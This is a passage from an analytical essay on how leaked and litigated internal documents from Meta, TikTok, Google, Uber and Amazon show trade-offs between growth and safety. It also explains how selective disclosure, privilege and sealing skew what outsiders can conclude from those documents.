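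According to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Accused by States of Features Addicting, Harming Kids*, TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek defended the company's record by citing safeguards that include default screen-time limits. Those limits exist, but TikTok's Trust & Safety team proposed a stronger measure, a "hard cap" for teenagers, while its Government Relations team preferred a limit that teenagers could turn off. Douyin had already imposed a cap of 40 minutes a day on verified users under 14, so TikTok could evidently build one, although American teenagers might have responded by lying about their age or moving to another app.

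The public record does not include the test itself. A judge has sealed the unredacted Kentucky complaint, and the available figures are averages without a margin of error. Results for teenagers who spent three or four hours a day on TikTok would be much more informative, since they are the ones a time limit should help.

### Scam advertising at Meta

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on documents in which Meta weighed its efforts to block fraud against the revenue it might lose. His articles appear in full in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024, Meta estimated that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. It separately estimated that ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year.

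According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. That limit included revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed both figures. He said the 10.1% was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true share was lower but would not provide it. He also said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

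Meta's own targets give some support to his point about the limit. The company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a reduction of 2.8 percentage points, or almost 19 times the 0.15% limit. The two figures could still be compatible, because Meta can resell the space when it blocks a scam ad. If it recovered 95% of the revenue from blocked ads, it could block ads worth 3% of its total revenue and lose only 0.15%. The documents Reuters describes do not show how much Meta recovers, so the limit could be either very tight or fairly loose.

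Meta's rule for banning advertisers also shows how it weighed mistaken bans against fraud. It banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If those predictions are accurate, banning everyone rated at 90% would remove nine fraudsters for every honest business. By not doing so, Meta treated one mistaken ban as worse than letting nine fraudsters continue. It did charge suspected scammers more for their ads, and Stone said that tests of these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in revenue.

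The documents do not include an estimate of how much money victims would have kept if Meta had done more. Scammers must usually take in more than their ads cost or go out of business, so as a rough minimum, victims probably lose more than a dollar for each dollar Meta earns from successful fraud. That would make a strict crackdown look worthwhile for society, though the cost to honest advertisers would reduce the gain.

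According to a Meta document from November 2024, the company was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk. The writer judged that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The writer also stated that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was the company's policy.

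A special team at Meta cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue in the second half of 2024. On annual sales of $18.4 billion, that reduction is worth about $1.8 billion a year. After what was described in a document as "follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

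Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Even if that is true, the episode shows that a workable remedy existed. Reuters could not learn what Zuckerberg had said or what the "Integrity Strategy pivot" in the same document involved, so his reasons remain unknown. The reasoning is clearer in an exchange from May 2025, when a staff member asked whether Meta would punish Chinese partners whose accounts were running banned ads, and a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

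### When the guardrail makes the decision

Only Daisy and private accounts have numbers for both sides of the trade-off.

| Case | Harm avoided | Growth lost | Sides stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Daisy | 0.20 points less comparison of likes; no change in how good younger users felt | 1.0% of revenue, 0.29% of time | Both, from a test |
| Private accounts by default | 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day | 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year | Both, from projections |
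| TikTok's prompt | No measure of harm | 1.5 minutes a day | Growth only |
| Meta's scam ads | No estimate of victims' savings | Limit of 0.15% of revenue | Growth only |

The gaps are partly a result of how guardrails work. For example, the team behind Instagram's "take a break" feature wanted to switch it on automatically, but the plan was to "disregard" any version that materially damaged growth metrics. Leaders regarded the automatic version as a "one-way door" because switching off a safety feature later "looks really bad", so the team could not test it on teenagers new to the app. Meta launched the optional version, and 0.45% of users adopted it, according to the school districts' brief.

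Without a test, Meta had no direct estimate of how much the automatic version would have helped, so nobody had to reject it knowing its estimated benefit. The executives, engineers and managers involved can all honestly say that they never chose growth over a child's safety. The executives who set a growth limit may have had no particular safety measure in mind, an engineer who drops a version for breaking the limit is following a rule, and the managers at the launch review see only the versions that remain.

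Differences in measurement have the same effect. For Daisy, Instagram could measure time on the app to within about a quarter of 1%, but it surveyed only about 2,700 younger users in each group. If their answers varied by about one point, as is typical on a five-point scale, chance alone could produce a gap of 0.05 points, or 1.5% of the average score. A measure that reduced time on the app by 0.3% and improved well-being by 1% would therefore show a definite loss of time but no definite gain in well-being. Surveying more people would fix this, but a team has little reason to pay for a bigger survey if the lost time already rules the measure out.

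Growth guardrails are sensible because small losses add up. A large platform makes many changes a year, and 20 changes that each reduce time spent by 0.3% would together reduce it by almost 6%. A manager who approved every small loss for a good cause could seriously damage the business without noticing. Small losses of safety add up too. If 50 ranking changes in a row each used all of Meta's 0.24% allowance, safety for teenagers would be about 13% worse.

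Someone still chose each limit and is responsible for what it predictably blocks. To judge a firm that relies on guardrails, a reader needs the document that set the limit, any requests for exceptions, and the replies. If teams could get exceptions for safety measures, the limit was only a prompt to think carefully. If managers refused every request, those refusals were decisions to put growth first. For Meta's scam team, a record of enforcement going past 0.15%, or of a manager stopping it there, would show whether Stone is right that the limit was not a hard one.

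## Allowing for the documents we do not see

Meta may well have a record of its scam team exceeding the 0.15% limit, or of a manager enforcing it. But most internal documents never reach outsiders. Someone has to write and keep the document, lawyers have to leave it alone, a plaintiff has to request and use it, a judge has to unseal it, and a reporter has to notice it.

The tobacco cases give an idea of how many documents we do not see. According to a US government web page, *About Tobacco Industry Documents*, Minnesota's lawyers chose nearly 7,000 of the several million British American Tobacco documents held at a depository in Guildford, England. If "several million" means five million, they took about one in 700. A selection that small won't be typical of the firm. Some stages of selection hide guilt and others exaggerate it, so a reader has to consider each one separately.

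### Studies nobody ran and words nobody wrote

If a firm never runs a study, there are no results to leak. In *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (October 2025), Judge Yvonne Williams described messages from the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta. In one set, Meta's researchers discussed efforts by its lawyers to limit the risk in lawsuits by blocking or redesigning research on harm to teenagers' mental health. She did not identify the studies or say whether Meta dropped any of them.

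A firm has more reason to block studies it expects to go badly, so blocking mostly hides evidence against the product, though a blocked study might have cleared it. The messages also bear on a public denial by Meta's president of global affairs, who said in October 2021 that the company does not commission research and then brush it under the carpet. They were written between November 2022 and July 2023, so they can't show that the denial was false when he made it.

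Lawyers also advise employees on what not to write. One guide for corporate lawyers, *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, warns that a note with a phrase such as "this is negligence" can become a smoking gun. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the two business groups filed in support of Meta, cites the guide as an example of routine legal advice. The advice is reasonable up to a point, since an engineer who writes "negligence" is usually guessing at a legal conclusion. But employees who follow it will leave out some sincere warnings as well as careless remarks, so a firm that trains its staff this way will look better than one whose staff write freely.

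### Google's disappearing chats

Above the Law (2024) reported that Google deleted many employees' chats after 24 hours, even after it knew of an antitrust investigation. *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025), a critical account, quotes training material that called chat "better than email" because Google did not retain it in the same way. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, once asked in a chat, "can we change the setting of this group to history off". He later testified that he knew history-off chats were deleted after a day even when Google had a legal duty to keep them.

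Two federal judges criticized the practice, but neither punished Google for it. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid creating a paper trail, but he did not need the missing chats to rule against the company. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on preserving evidence "may well be sanctionable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. She also had enough evidence to rule against Google without the chats.

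Most of the messages Google deleted were probably routine, and some might have helped the company. But employees who know which channel keeps no record can use it for sensitive subjects, so damaging messages are more likely than others to disappear. Mehta used this to explain why the case lacked the "nakedly anticompetitive communications" that came out in earlier cases such as the one against Microsoft. By the same reasoning, the lack of blunt messages in Google's files is weak evidence that nobody there thought in those terms.

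Those cases were about competition, but Google also owns YouTube, whose staff presumably used the same chat system to discuss safety. If so, comparing YouTube with Meta by the number of shocking chats will make YouTube look better than it should.

### What Meta's lawyers changed and withheld

The July 2023 presentation on young people's well-being is the best-documented case of lawyers editing research before executives saw it. According to MLex (2026), jurors in Oakland learned on August 25, 2026, that one company lawyer, soon joined by at least five more, had edited slides meant for Adam Mosseri and for Instagram's head of product, Max Eulenstein. The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate.

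Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, wrote at the time that the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions". Meagan Palatino, also on the well-being team, guessed that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail" leading to people who might have to testify. Palatino also copied out an instruction from a lawyer, who wanted the deck buttoned up "so there's no litigation exposure risk for Max or Adam". Though secondhand, the instruction is better evidence of the edits' purpose than Palatino's guess.

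When the states' lawyers showed Mosseri the chat, he said, "This is all news to me." He denied having ever "encouraged people to bring less information to me" and said that legal review was meant to give leaders the best possible information. He could be right about his own conduct, since staff can protect an executive who never asked them to. Fogu testified that the team put the removed data later in the deck, which could be checked against the final slides. Fogu also testified that the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024.

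Judges have disagreed about how to view this kind of advice. Williams considered four documents, one of which seems to be the same chat. She found that lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work while Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. She held that the messages fell under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from legal advice that a client uses to commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Meta called the exchanges routine and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

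In January 2026 a federal court and a state court in California refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to the same four documents. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported the federal ruling. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and it noted that versions from before and after the advice still existed. The state court held that privilege covers advice about the direction of future research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

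The District of Columbia's appeals court left Williams's orders in place in July. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court said it would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion. It therefore did not endorse her reading over the Californian one.

In May a federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over the original slide deck but let it withhold the lawyers' messages, as Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reported. On the day Fogu testified, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers overruled earlier decisions that had let Meta black out parts of the chat, because she thought those parts contained business advice from lawyers. Without that mid-trial ruling, the jury would not have seen the full chat.

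On the evidence so far, Meta's lawyers probably did not destroy research, but they did change what the staff's slides said, and this kind of editing mostly hides evidence of guilt. The business groups are right that lawyers often cut speculation and loose wording, but it's harder to see how that explains the removal of a ratio, unless someone doubted the measurement.

Firms also withhold documents that were never privileged. Pichai admitted marking emails as privileged "just to indicate that they were confidential", according to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. In the case over the books Meta used to train its AI models, a federal judge in the Northern District of California reviewed Meta's redactions and found that some covered legal advice, while others hid an employee carrying out a business policy. OpenAI told authors suing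 it that it knew of no non-privileged reasons for deleting two book datasets (Stein, 2026).

Even a proper claim of privilege can hide evidence that favors the firm. Meta's legal team was among the five teams that wanted private accounts for teenagers in 2020. If its lawyers often pushed for more protection, much of the evidence may be in files Meta has chosen to withhold.

### What nobody asked for in time

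Plaintiffs can request only material they know about, and sometimes they request it too late. The states accused Meta of removing one account belonging to a child under 13 while leaving the same child's other accounts open. In June 2024 they requested data showing which accounts Meta had matched to each other. According to the *Joint Letter Brief on Meta’s Response to State Attorneys Generals’ Request*, Meta replied that it keeps its general tables of linked accounts for only 50 to 90 days.

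Meta had older records of the linked accounts it had acted on, but was missing data on those it had left alone, which were the ones the states wanted to count. Meta said it had no reason to expect such a request. The states answered that they had made the accusation in their complaint nearly 17 months earlier. Whoever is right, anyone who relies on the surviving records will miss most of Meta's failures to enforce.

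Time limits can also hurt the firm. By default, Meta's document searches in the case covered January 2012 to April 2024. Meta released Teen Accounts later in 2024, so most records of the final months of work on them, and of whether they helped, fall outside that period. The states noted that the court had never declared later material irrelevant, and Meta has produced some. But a reader using the main collection will see years of refusals and little of what followed.

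### Who chose, what stayed sealed and what made the news

The lawyers who picked the Guildford documents wanted those most relevant to the trial and to Minnesota's population. Minnesota had few Black or Hispanic residents, so they chose few documents about marketing cigarettes to those groups. Someone who used only that set might conclude that the company had little interest in either group. Plaintiffs pick the worst documents on the subjects of their lawsuit, which exaggerates a company's guilt on those subjects, but their selection can hide its guilt on others. Minnesota's lawyers also made a larger selection from the whole litigation, about 380,000 of 27 million pages, or 1.4%.

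A whistleblower also chooses which documents to disclose, but only from those one employee can open and copy. At a trial, the firm can at least add documents of its own. After the jury saw the 2023 chat, Meta's lawyer produced an email from the same year in which the well-being team told Mosseri about a "refreshed vision for teen protection".

Sealing removes more evidence from view. In the public copy of the letter about child accounts, the states cite several Meta documents by number, but their descriptions of the contents are blanked out. A reader can tell that the states thought these documents helped their case, but not whether they were right. Because the firm is usually the one asking for secrecy, and can often publish favorable documents itself, sealing mostly hides documents that count against it. Settlements also keep documents from becoming public. Meta signed its agreement with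 the states on August 25, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The jury saw the chat that same day, so the exhibits planned for later in the trial probably never reached a jury.

Reporters are the last filter, and they tend to exaggerate. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* described Williams's decision as the ruling of a federal court, but she sits on a local one. More importantly, she wrote in a footnote that she had found only probable cause, and that whether Meta had committed misconduct was not before her. The article did print Meta's denial. Newspapers also have little reason to report that a team proposed a safety feature and its managers approved it without argument, so even a careful reader of the news will see a disproportionate share of refusals.

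### How much one document should count

Readers can allow for all this by asking how likely they would be to see a document if the firm were careless, and how likely if it were careful. "Careful" here means willing to give up a reasonable amount of growth for safety. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it tells a reader how far to shift the odds:

odds after seeing the document = odds before × likelihood ratio

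To illustrate, suppose a careful firm has 50,000 employees, and 1% of them write one alarming message a year, for a total of 500. If employees at a careless firm of the same size are twice as likely to write one, the total there is 1,000. Now suppose a newspaper prints ten messages from one of these firms. Even if nine out of ten alarming messages never get out, the newspaper would have 50 to choose from at the careful firm and 100 at the careless one. It could find ten at either, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and readers learn almost nothing from the ten messages about which kind of firm it is. The messages might still be strong evidence on a narrower point, such as what one executive had been told.

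A record of managers refusing a safety measure that had worked in a test is much better evidence of carelessness. If the chance of finding such a record is 0.6 at a careless firm and 0.1 at a careful one, which might refuse for some good reason, the likelihood ratio is 6. A reader who began with a 20% probability that the firm was careless (odds of 1 to 4) should move to 60% (odds of 6 to 4), which still leaves a 40% chance that the firm was careful.

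When several documents describe one decision, multiplying the odds by 6 for each of them overstates the evidence. Suppose the reader also has a chat in which an engineer complains about the refusal, and a slide that mentions it. Once managers have refused a measure, people will probably talk about it at either kind of firm. If the chance of finding the chat is then 0.9 at a careless firm and 0.8 at a careful one, the chat multiplies the odds by only 1.125. If the same goes for the slide, the three documents together multiply the odds by about 7.6, and the probability is 65%. Multiplying by 6 three times would give 216 and raise the probability to 98%.

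A refusal of a different measure adds more, but usually less than another factor of 6, because the same executive may have made both decisions or the same growth guardrail may have blocked both measures. If a firm that has already refused once has a 0.7 probability of refusing again when it is careless, and 0.3 when it is careful, a second refusal multiplies the odds that the firm is careless by 2.3. The two refusals together bring the probability that it is careless to 78%.

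The filters change the ratio between these figures only when they affect the two kinds of firm differently. If half of all refusals stay hidden at both, the chance of seeing one falls to 0.3 for careless firms and 0.05 for careful firms, and the ratio is still 6. If careless firms hide two-thirds of their refusals and careful firms hide none, the chances are 0.2 and 0.1, and the ratio drops to 2.

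Hiding has a bigger effect on what a reader can conclude from finding nothing. With no filters, a search that turns up no refusal should multiply the odds that a firm is careless by 0.44 (0.4 divided by 0.9), which cuts them by more than half. If careless firms hide two-thirds of their refusals, the multiplier is 0.89, so finding nothing barely lowers the odds. Anyone who looks for frank messages at Google is in roughly this position.

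Nobody knows these probabilities, and two honest readers could choose very different values. Choosing them is still useful because the readers must then state where they differ. Someone who thinks careful firms often turn down tested safety measures will find such a refusal less shocking, and can look for examples.

### Why firms that study harm look worse

The states' case against Meta "relied heavily on Meta's own internal research and communications", according to EPIC, a privacy group. A company that had done no research would have left the states with much less evidence.

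A firm that studies its products' harms can look worse after a leak than an equally harmful firm that doesn't. If one firm runs 30 studies and a third of them find something alarming, a leak could put ten damning presentations in the newspapers, while a firm that ran no studies would keep a clean record. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch's catalogue of 31 Meta studies therefore can't show that Instagram is worse than a rival that seldom checked for harm. The comment on a YouTube slide deck that the company was not measuring well-being might describe a bigger failing than many of Meta's findings, though it is less newsworthy.

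Counting the studies that found nothing wrong would help, because the share of alarming results is more informative than their number. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since a firm's suspicion of a serious harm may lead it to do more research. Research does legitimately count against a firm if its managers learned of a danger and did nothing, because they behaved worse than managers who had no warning.

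Not looking for evidence of a problem can also help a firm in court. In their dispute with Meta over child accounts, the states wanted data from "Happy Birthday" posts partly to prove that the company had actual knowledge of users under 13. That knowledge would be harder to prove if a firm had never searched for such data.

### Whether exposure reduced the research

Many researchers fear that leaks and lawsuits lead firms to stop studying harm. The incentive is real, but there is little public evidence of its effect. Measuring a decline at Meta would require a count of its studies before and after Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021, and no such count seems to have been published.

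The nearest evidence comes from the 2023 chat, in which Cristina Foung, a member of the well-being team, wrote that the lawyers' edits were "of course to avoid more facebook files", a reference to the newspaper series based on Haugen's documents. This supports the idea that the leak changed how Meta handled research, though it is only one employee's view. By then the company also faced a large federal lawsuit and an advanced investigation by the states, so the leak may not have been the main cause.

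The same chat shows that two years after the leak, Instagram's staff were still measuring how often teenagers saw harmful content and preparing to tell their bosses. In that case, the leak seems to have affected what the slides said more than whether staff did the research. The messages about blocking or redesigning studies suggest a worse problem. A list of the studies that Meta's researchers proposed, and what happened to each, would show how common it was.

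The 2026 settlement with the states sets up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, Scientific American reported. An outside body could ask questions that a company's lawyers would discourage, and publish answers they would rather keep private. But it would need access to Meta's logs and experiments to replace what the company's own researchers can do. A survey by outsiders also wouldn't show what executives knew.

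### Getting a fairer sample

The most useful change would be to choose documents by a rule that ignores their content. Random sampling does this, but the results depend heavily on what the researcher samples. If 50,000 employees each send 5,000 messages a year, and 500 of those 250 million messages are alarming, a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none of the 500.

Sampling decisions at random is better. Suppose a court let researchers draw 100 random reviews of proposed safety measures from a firm's files, and managers had rejected 40 of the measures because of their effect on growth. The true share across all the firm's reviews would be about 40%, give or take ten percentage points. The researchers could do the same at another firm and compare the two shares, which they could not do with collected quotations.

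For a single product, it may be simpler to ask for every launch decision in a given period. A complete list for 2020 would show whether Instagram's refusal of private accounts was typical of that year. The list should include proposals as well as launches, because the team behind "take a break" planned to discard versions that hurt growth before any manager had to reject them.

When lawyers pick individual documents, they should produce the whole thread, earlier drafts and anything the writers linked to. A slide deck that employees edit online can change after someone links to it, so the version matters. Courts seem increasingly willing to deal with such details. In July 2026, in a case about class action settlements, Judge John Bates agreed with the plaintiffs on how to handle short messages and hyperlinked documents and how to check that a search had worked, according to eDiscovery Today's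 *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026).

Structured data, meaning tables from a firm's databases, avoids some of the filters because software records events automatically, regardless of any possible lawsuit. But it can be hard to search and disclose. For the birthday data, the states suggested looking for the numbers 10, 11 or 12 near the words "Happy" and "Birthday". Meta pointed out that this would also catch someone wishing a friend a happy birthday on March 10. It also argued that a privacy law barred it from revealing what users had written, and that its engineers would have to search three trillion rows. The states offered to accept the matching rows without the messages, or only those from public posts. Reading a random sample of the public matches would show how many were false.

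The privilege log is the main check on documents that stay secret. It lists what a firm has withheld, usually with dates, names and a reason for each item. A researcher can't read the withheld documents but can see whether they cluster around a particular decision. However, the logs can be too long to check easily. In *Affinity Credit Union v. Apple*, the plaintiffs challenged tens of thousands of entries, and Westmore (2026) wrote that the court lacked the resources to resolve the dispute in good time. She suggested a special master, an outsider appointed by the court to do such work.

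There too, a special master could read a random sample of a few hundred entries to estimate how many documents the firm had wrongly withheld.

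## Patterns that recur across firms, and cases that do not fit

Even without a random sample of a firm's decisions, readers can compare firms by recording the same eight facts about each disclosed decision. A fixed list keeps a vivid chat message from counting for more than a dull memo about the same choice. It also shows when a document contains little beyond a shocking phrase.

### A coding sheet for decisions

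The last column below covers Instagram's filters that imitate plastic surgery. Most of the entries come from the school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, so the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the evidence.

| Fact | How to record it | Instagram's cosmetic filters |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | One harm per row | Worse body image, mainly among teenage girls |
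| Date first recorded | The earliest dated warning | October 2019 or earlier |
| Highest person told | Someone who replied or decided | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Remedy proposed | Specific enough to launch | A lasting ban |
| Growth cost stated | The figure, or "feared but not measured" | "negative growth impact"; no figure |
| Decision | Who made it, and when | Zuckerberg let the filters return in May 2020, after a temporary ban, but kept them out of Instagram's effects gallery |
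| Delay | From warning to remedy, and from proposal to remedy | More than six years on either count |
| Public statement at the time | What the firm told users | To fill in |

The states' complaint left Zuckerberg's motive open. The brief quotes a document that names "competitiveness/growth" as a key consideration, so growth was at least part of the reason. The lawyers don't list the other considerations, which may have included the wishes of adults who like the filters. A senior executive emailed Zuckerberg, "I don't think it's the right call given the risks", and described a daughter's hospital stays for body dysmorphia, a distorted view of one's own looks. The August 2026 settlement between Meta and the states bans the filters for minors (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*).

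The length of a delay depends on which document the count starts from. In an August 2018 email, Guy Rosen, a senior Meta executive, wrote that strangers messaging girls they had found on the company's apps was "where all the bad stuff happens". A July 2020 document listed gaps in child safety, and its author called the reasoning behind them "less than compelling", Fortune (2024) reported. Instagram restricted messages from adults to minors in March 2021, eight months after the July 2020 document and 31 months after Rosen's email.

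### How much the comparison covers

The cases come from Meta, TikTok, Snap, YouTube, Uber and Amazon. The harms are compulsive use, damage to body image, sexual exploitation, material about suicide and self-harm, use by children under 13, assaults during rides, and warehouse injuries. Well over half the evidence is about Meta.

The first four firms are defendants in the same litigation, and the same lawyers searched their files for the same kinds of evidence, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of a common pattern than it appears. The Uber and Amazon documents came out by other routes and are a better check, although a reporter and a Senate committee also look for evidence of problems.

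The evidence is uneven even within one ruling. In the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited evidence of each firm's interest in schools. For Meta, she cited the email about sneaking a look at a phone in chemistry class. Snap had found that users add 47% more friends from group chats in back-to-school months. TikTok executives wanted to talk to their contacts at the national Parent Teacher Association after children on a panel admitted lying about their birthdates. YouTube staff had looked into having students watch video lectures at home, which many teachers would consider a good idea. None of these passages identifies a remedy or a decision.

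Most of the context for YouTube's best-known documents is also missing. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that one of them contains the words "we aspire to create an app that is … addictive". The quotation omits the words just before "addictive", a term that people who make apps sometimes use as praise. Another YouTube document is known for the phrase "viewer addiction". To use either document as evidence of motive, a reader would need its date, the writer's rank and some sign that managers adopted the goal. KGUN 9's *Unsealed court docs allege Meta knew for years about harms* reports that Google has called the allegations "simply not true" and said the lawsuits misunderstand how YouTube works.

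Kentucky's 2024 complaint against TikTok cites the company's finding that a user forms a habit after watching 260 videos, which the state said could take less than 35 minutes. That is true if every video lasts eight seconds, but at 30 seconds each it would take more than two hours. Growth teams at many firms look for a point after which new users tend to stay, and people who watch 260 videos may stay because they liked the app from the start. Without evidence linking the threshold to lost sleep or distress, the figure is evidence of TikTok's growth targets rather than of harm. TikTok said the complaint relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents.

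### Long delays between warning and remedy

The longest delay in these documents began in 2009, when Facebook's founding engineer proposed letting parents monitor and limit their children's accounts. Chris Cox, now Meta's chief product officer, replied that the idea was "nice to have" but seemed like "a bunch of work". Meta launched parental controls on Instagram in 2022 and on Facebook in 2023.

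The fourteen-year delay may not show that the company put growth ahead of safety, since Cox's quoted reply is about effort and young companies put off many good ideas. The language in later documents is more hostile, and one includes the line "Parents are a killjoy." But only 0.15% of young Facebook users were enrolled in the controls once they existed, so launching the same optional controls ten years earlier might have protected very few children.

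Quiet Mode, which silences Instagram's notifications, is a better example. Meta's internal research found that 43.3% of teenagers who used the app weekly had at least one session between midnight and 4 a.m. Safety teams had proposed tools of this kind since 2017, and Instagram launched Quiet Mode in 2023 as an optional setting. A former employee who helped develop it testified that the company had weakened it because of worries about growth and use.

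Uber had different reasons to delay safety measures. The New York Times reported in August 2025, from sealed court records, that Uber had identified several promising ways to reduce sexual assaults, including mandatory video recording and matching women passengers with women drivers. The company delayed some of these measures and declined to require others. It had let women drivers in Saudi Arabia choose women passengers since 2019, but began a pilot in the United States only in 2025. About one in five of its American drivers is a woman, so matching could mean long waits, and it also risked discrimination suits. Neither obstacle applies to cameras, though they raise privacy questions.

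TikTok provides the best counterexample. In April 2020, the month Meta's leaders told researchers that private accounts would get no new default settings, TikTok turned off direct messages for everyone under 16. This probably hurt TikTok less than it would have hurt Instagram, because people mostly use TikTok to watch videos from strangers. The rule also depended on children giving their real ages. Even so, TikTok removed a way for strangers to reach young teenagers while Instagram was still studying the question.

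### Safety staff advise and others decide

Meta's refusal of private accounts in August 2020, when only the growth team opposed a launch, is the clearest case of this pattern. The filters are another, since a large majority of the 18 outside experts Meta consulted wanted a ban. (The states' complaint counted 21.)

In a third case, Meta's researchers worked on software to recognize posts likely to make people compare their looks with other people's, so that Instagram could stop recommending them to vulnerable teenagers. A former employee testified that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, did not approve the project, and that a data scientist and an engineer then quit. The testimony quoted in the school districts' brief gives no reason for his decision, so the effect the project would have had on growth is unknown, even though the case otherwise resembles the others.

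At Amazon, the conflict was over the speed of work. In a 2024 report, the US Senate committee that oversees labor policy described two internal studies. Project Soteria, begun in 2020, found a link between speed and injuries. Its team recommended keeping two pandemic measures (a pause in disciplining slow workers and more time off), but Amazon's leaders declined. Project Elderwand then estimated that a worker could pick 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift before the risk of back injury became too high. Amazon did not adopt that limit.

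Amazon said the report was factually wrong and that a second internal team had found the Soteria analysis invalid. If that team reviewed the analysis before the leaders made their decision, the leaders may have believed the better study. If the review began afterward, it looks more like a justification. The dates on the two documents would show whether the review or the decision came first.

Staffing records can reveal priorities even when nobody formally rejects a proposal. One Meta employee wrote, "Child safety is an explicit non-goal this half." The phrase is less harsh than it sounds, because a "non-goal" in planning jargon is something a team will not work on for now. A document showing that five engineers and three data specialists covered "all child safety problems" is stronger evidence that child safety was a low priority.

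Safety staff sometimes win. Meta banned the filters in October 2019 before it had finished consulting experts, and in 2021 its leaders launched a weaker form of private accounts despite the growth team's objections. Any firm also needs someone to weigh safety advice against other aims, because a team responsible only for preventing harm will tend to recommend too many restrictions. It would help to know how often the safety team's advice prevails, but the lawyers had little reason to look for cases where it did.

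### Take a Break and other tools that few people use

Instagram's Take a Break, which reminds people to stop scrolling, is unusually well documented. Mosseri announced it in a blog post on December 7, 2021, the day before he testified to Congress about young people's well-being. He wrote that "more than 90 percent" of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. He did not say what share of teenagers set them, and Meta's staff had predicted that more than 99% would never use the feature.

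The prediction was about right. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports testimony from George Volichenko, the former Instagram data scientist whose team wanted the reminders on by default. They found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had switched the tool on and then taken the break. A later review put uptake at 0.2%, and the brief gives 0.45%. An internal document that jurors saw gave 1.8%, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

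These figures probably differ because they come from different dates and count different things. Taking a break is a stricter measure than turning on a reminder. If 90% of the teenagers in the highest figure kept the reminders on, they would make up only about 1.6% of all teenage users.

Mosseri agreed in court that parents could not have known how few teenagers would use the reminders, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reported that he also said the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". He called the early figures "entirely moot" because Meta turned the reminders on by default for teenagers in late 2024. The states' lawyer pointed out that Meta made this change after the states had sued.

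Volichenko conceded to Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, that even 0.2% of teenage users meant hundreds of thousands of people. Stekloff also asked whether one of the company's communications about the tool had been a sham, and Volichenko answered, "No, it was accurate." He objected that Meta's goal was not ambitious enough. His testimony weakens the accusation of lying, but not the objection to the product decision. The blog post's 90% could also be accurate and still mislead a parent who took it to mean that the tool was popular.

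Several documents suggest that Meta valued such tools because they helped its reputation. By March 2020, its main response to concerns about overuse was a display of how much time people had spent on its apps. Staff had found that the totals were wrong and considered removing the display, but they worried about losing "the credibility we now have" with outside groups working on mental health. In her June 2026 order, the judge at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited another document suggesting that Take a Break and Quiet Mode "served as proof points". Volichenko said that when he raised the low figures, he was told not to worry, because his team existed partly to protect Meta in coming lawsuits. Ortutay reported a stronger version, in which this was the team's primary purpose.

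TikTok's staff wrote similar things about Family Pairing, which links a parent's account to a child's, calling it a "PR defensive weapon" in one document. Early in 2023 the company told its safety team to finish new parental controls by March 23, the day its chief executive would appear before Congress. One employee called Family Pairing "kinda useless" because children could unlink their accounts at any time. TikTok's spokesman has nevertheless cited the feature as evidence of the firm's commitment to safety.

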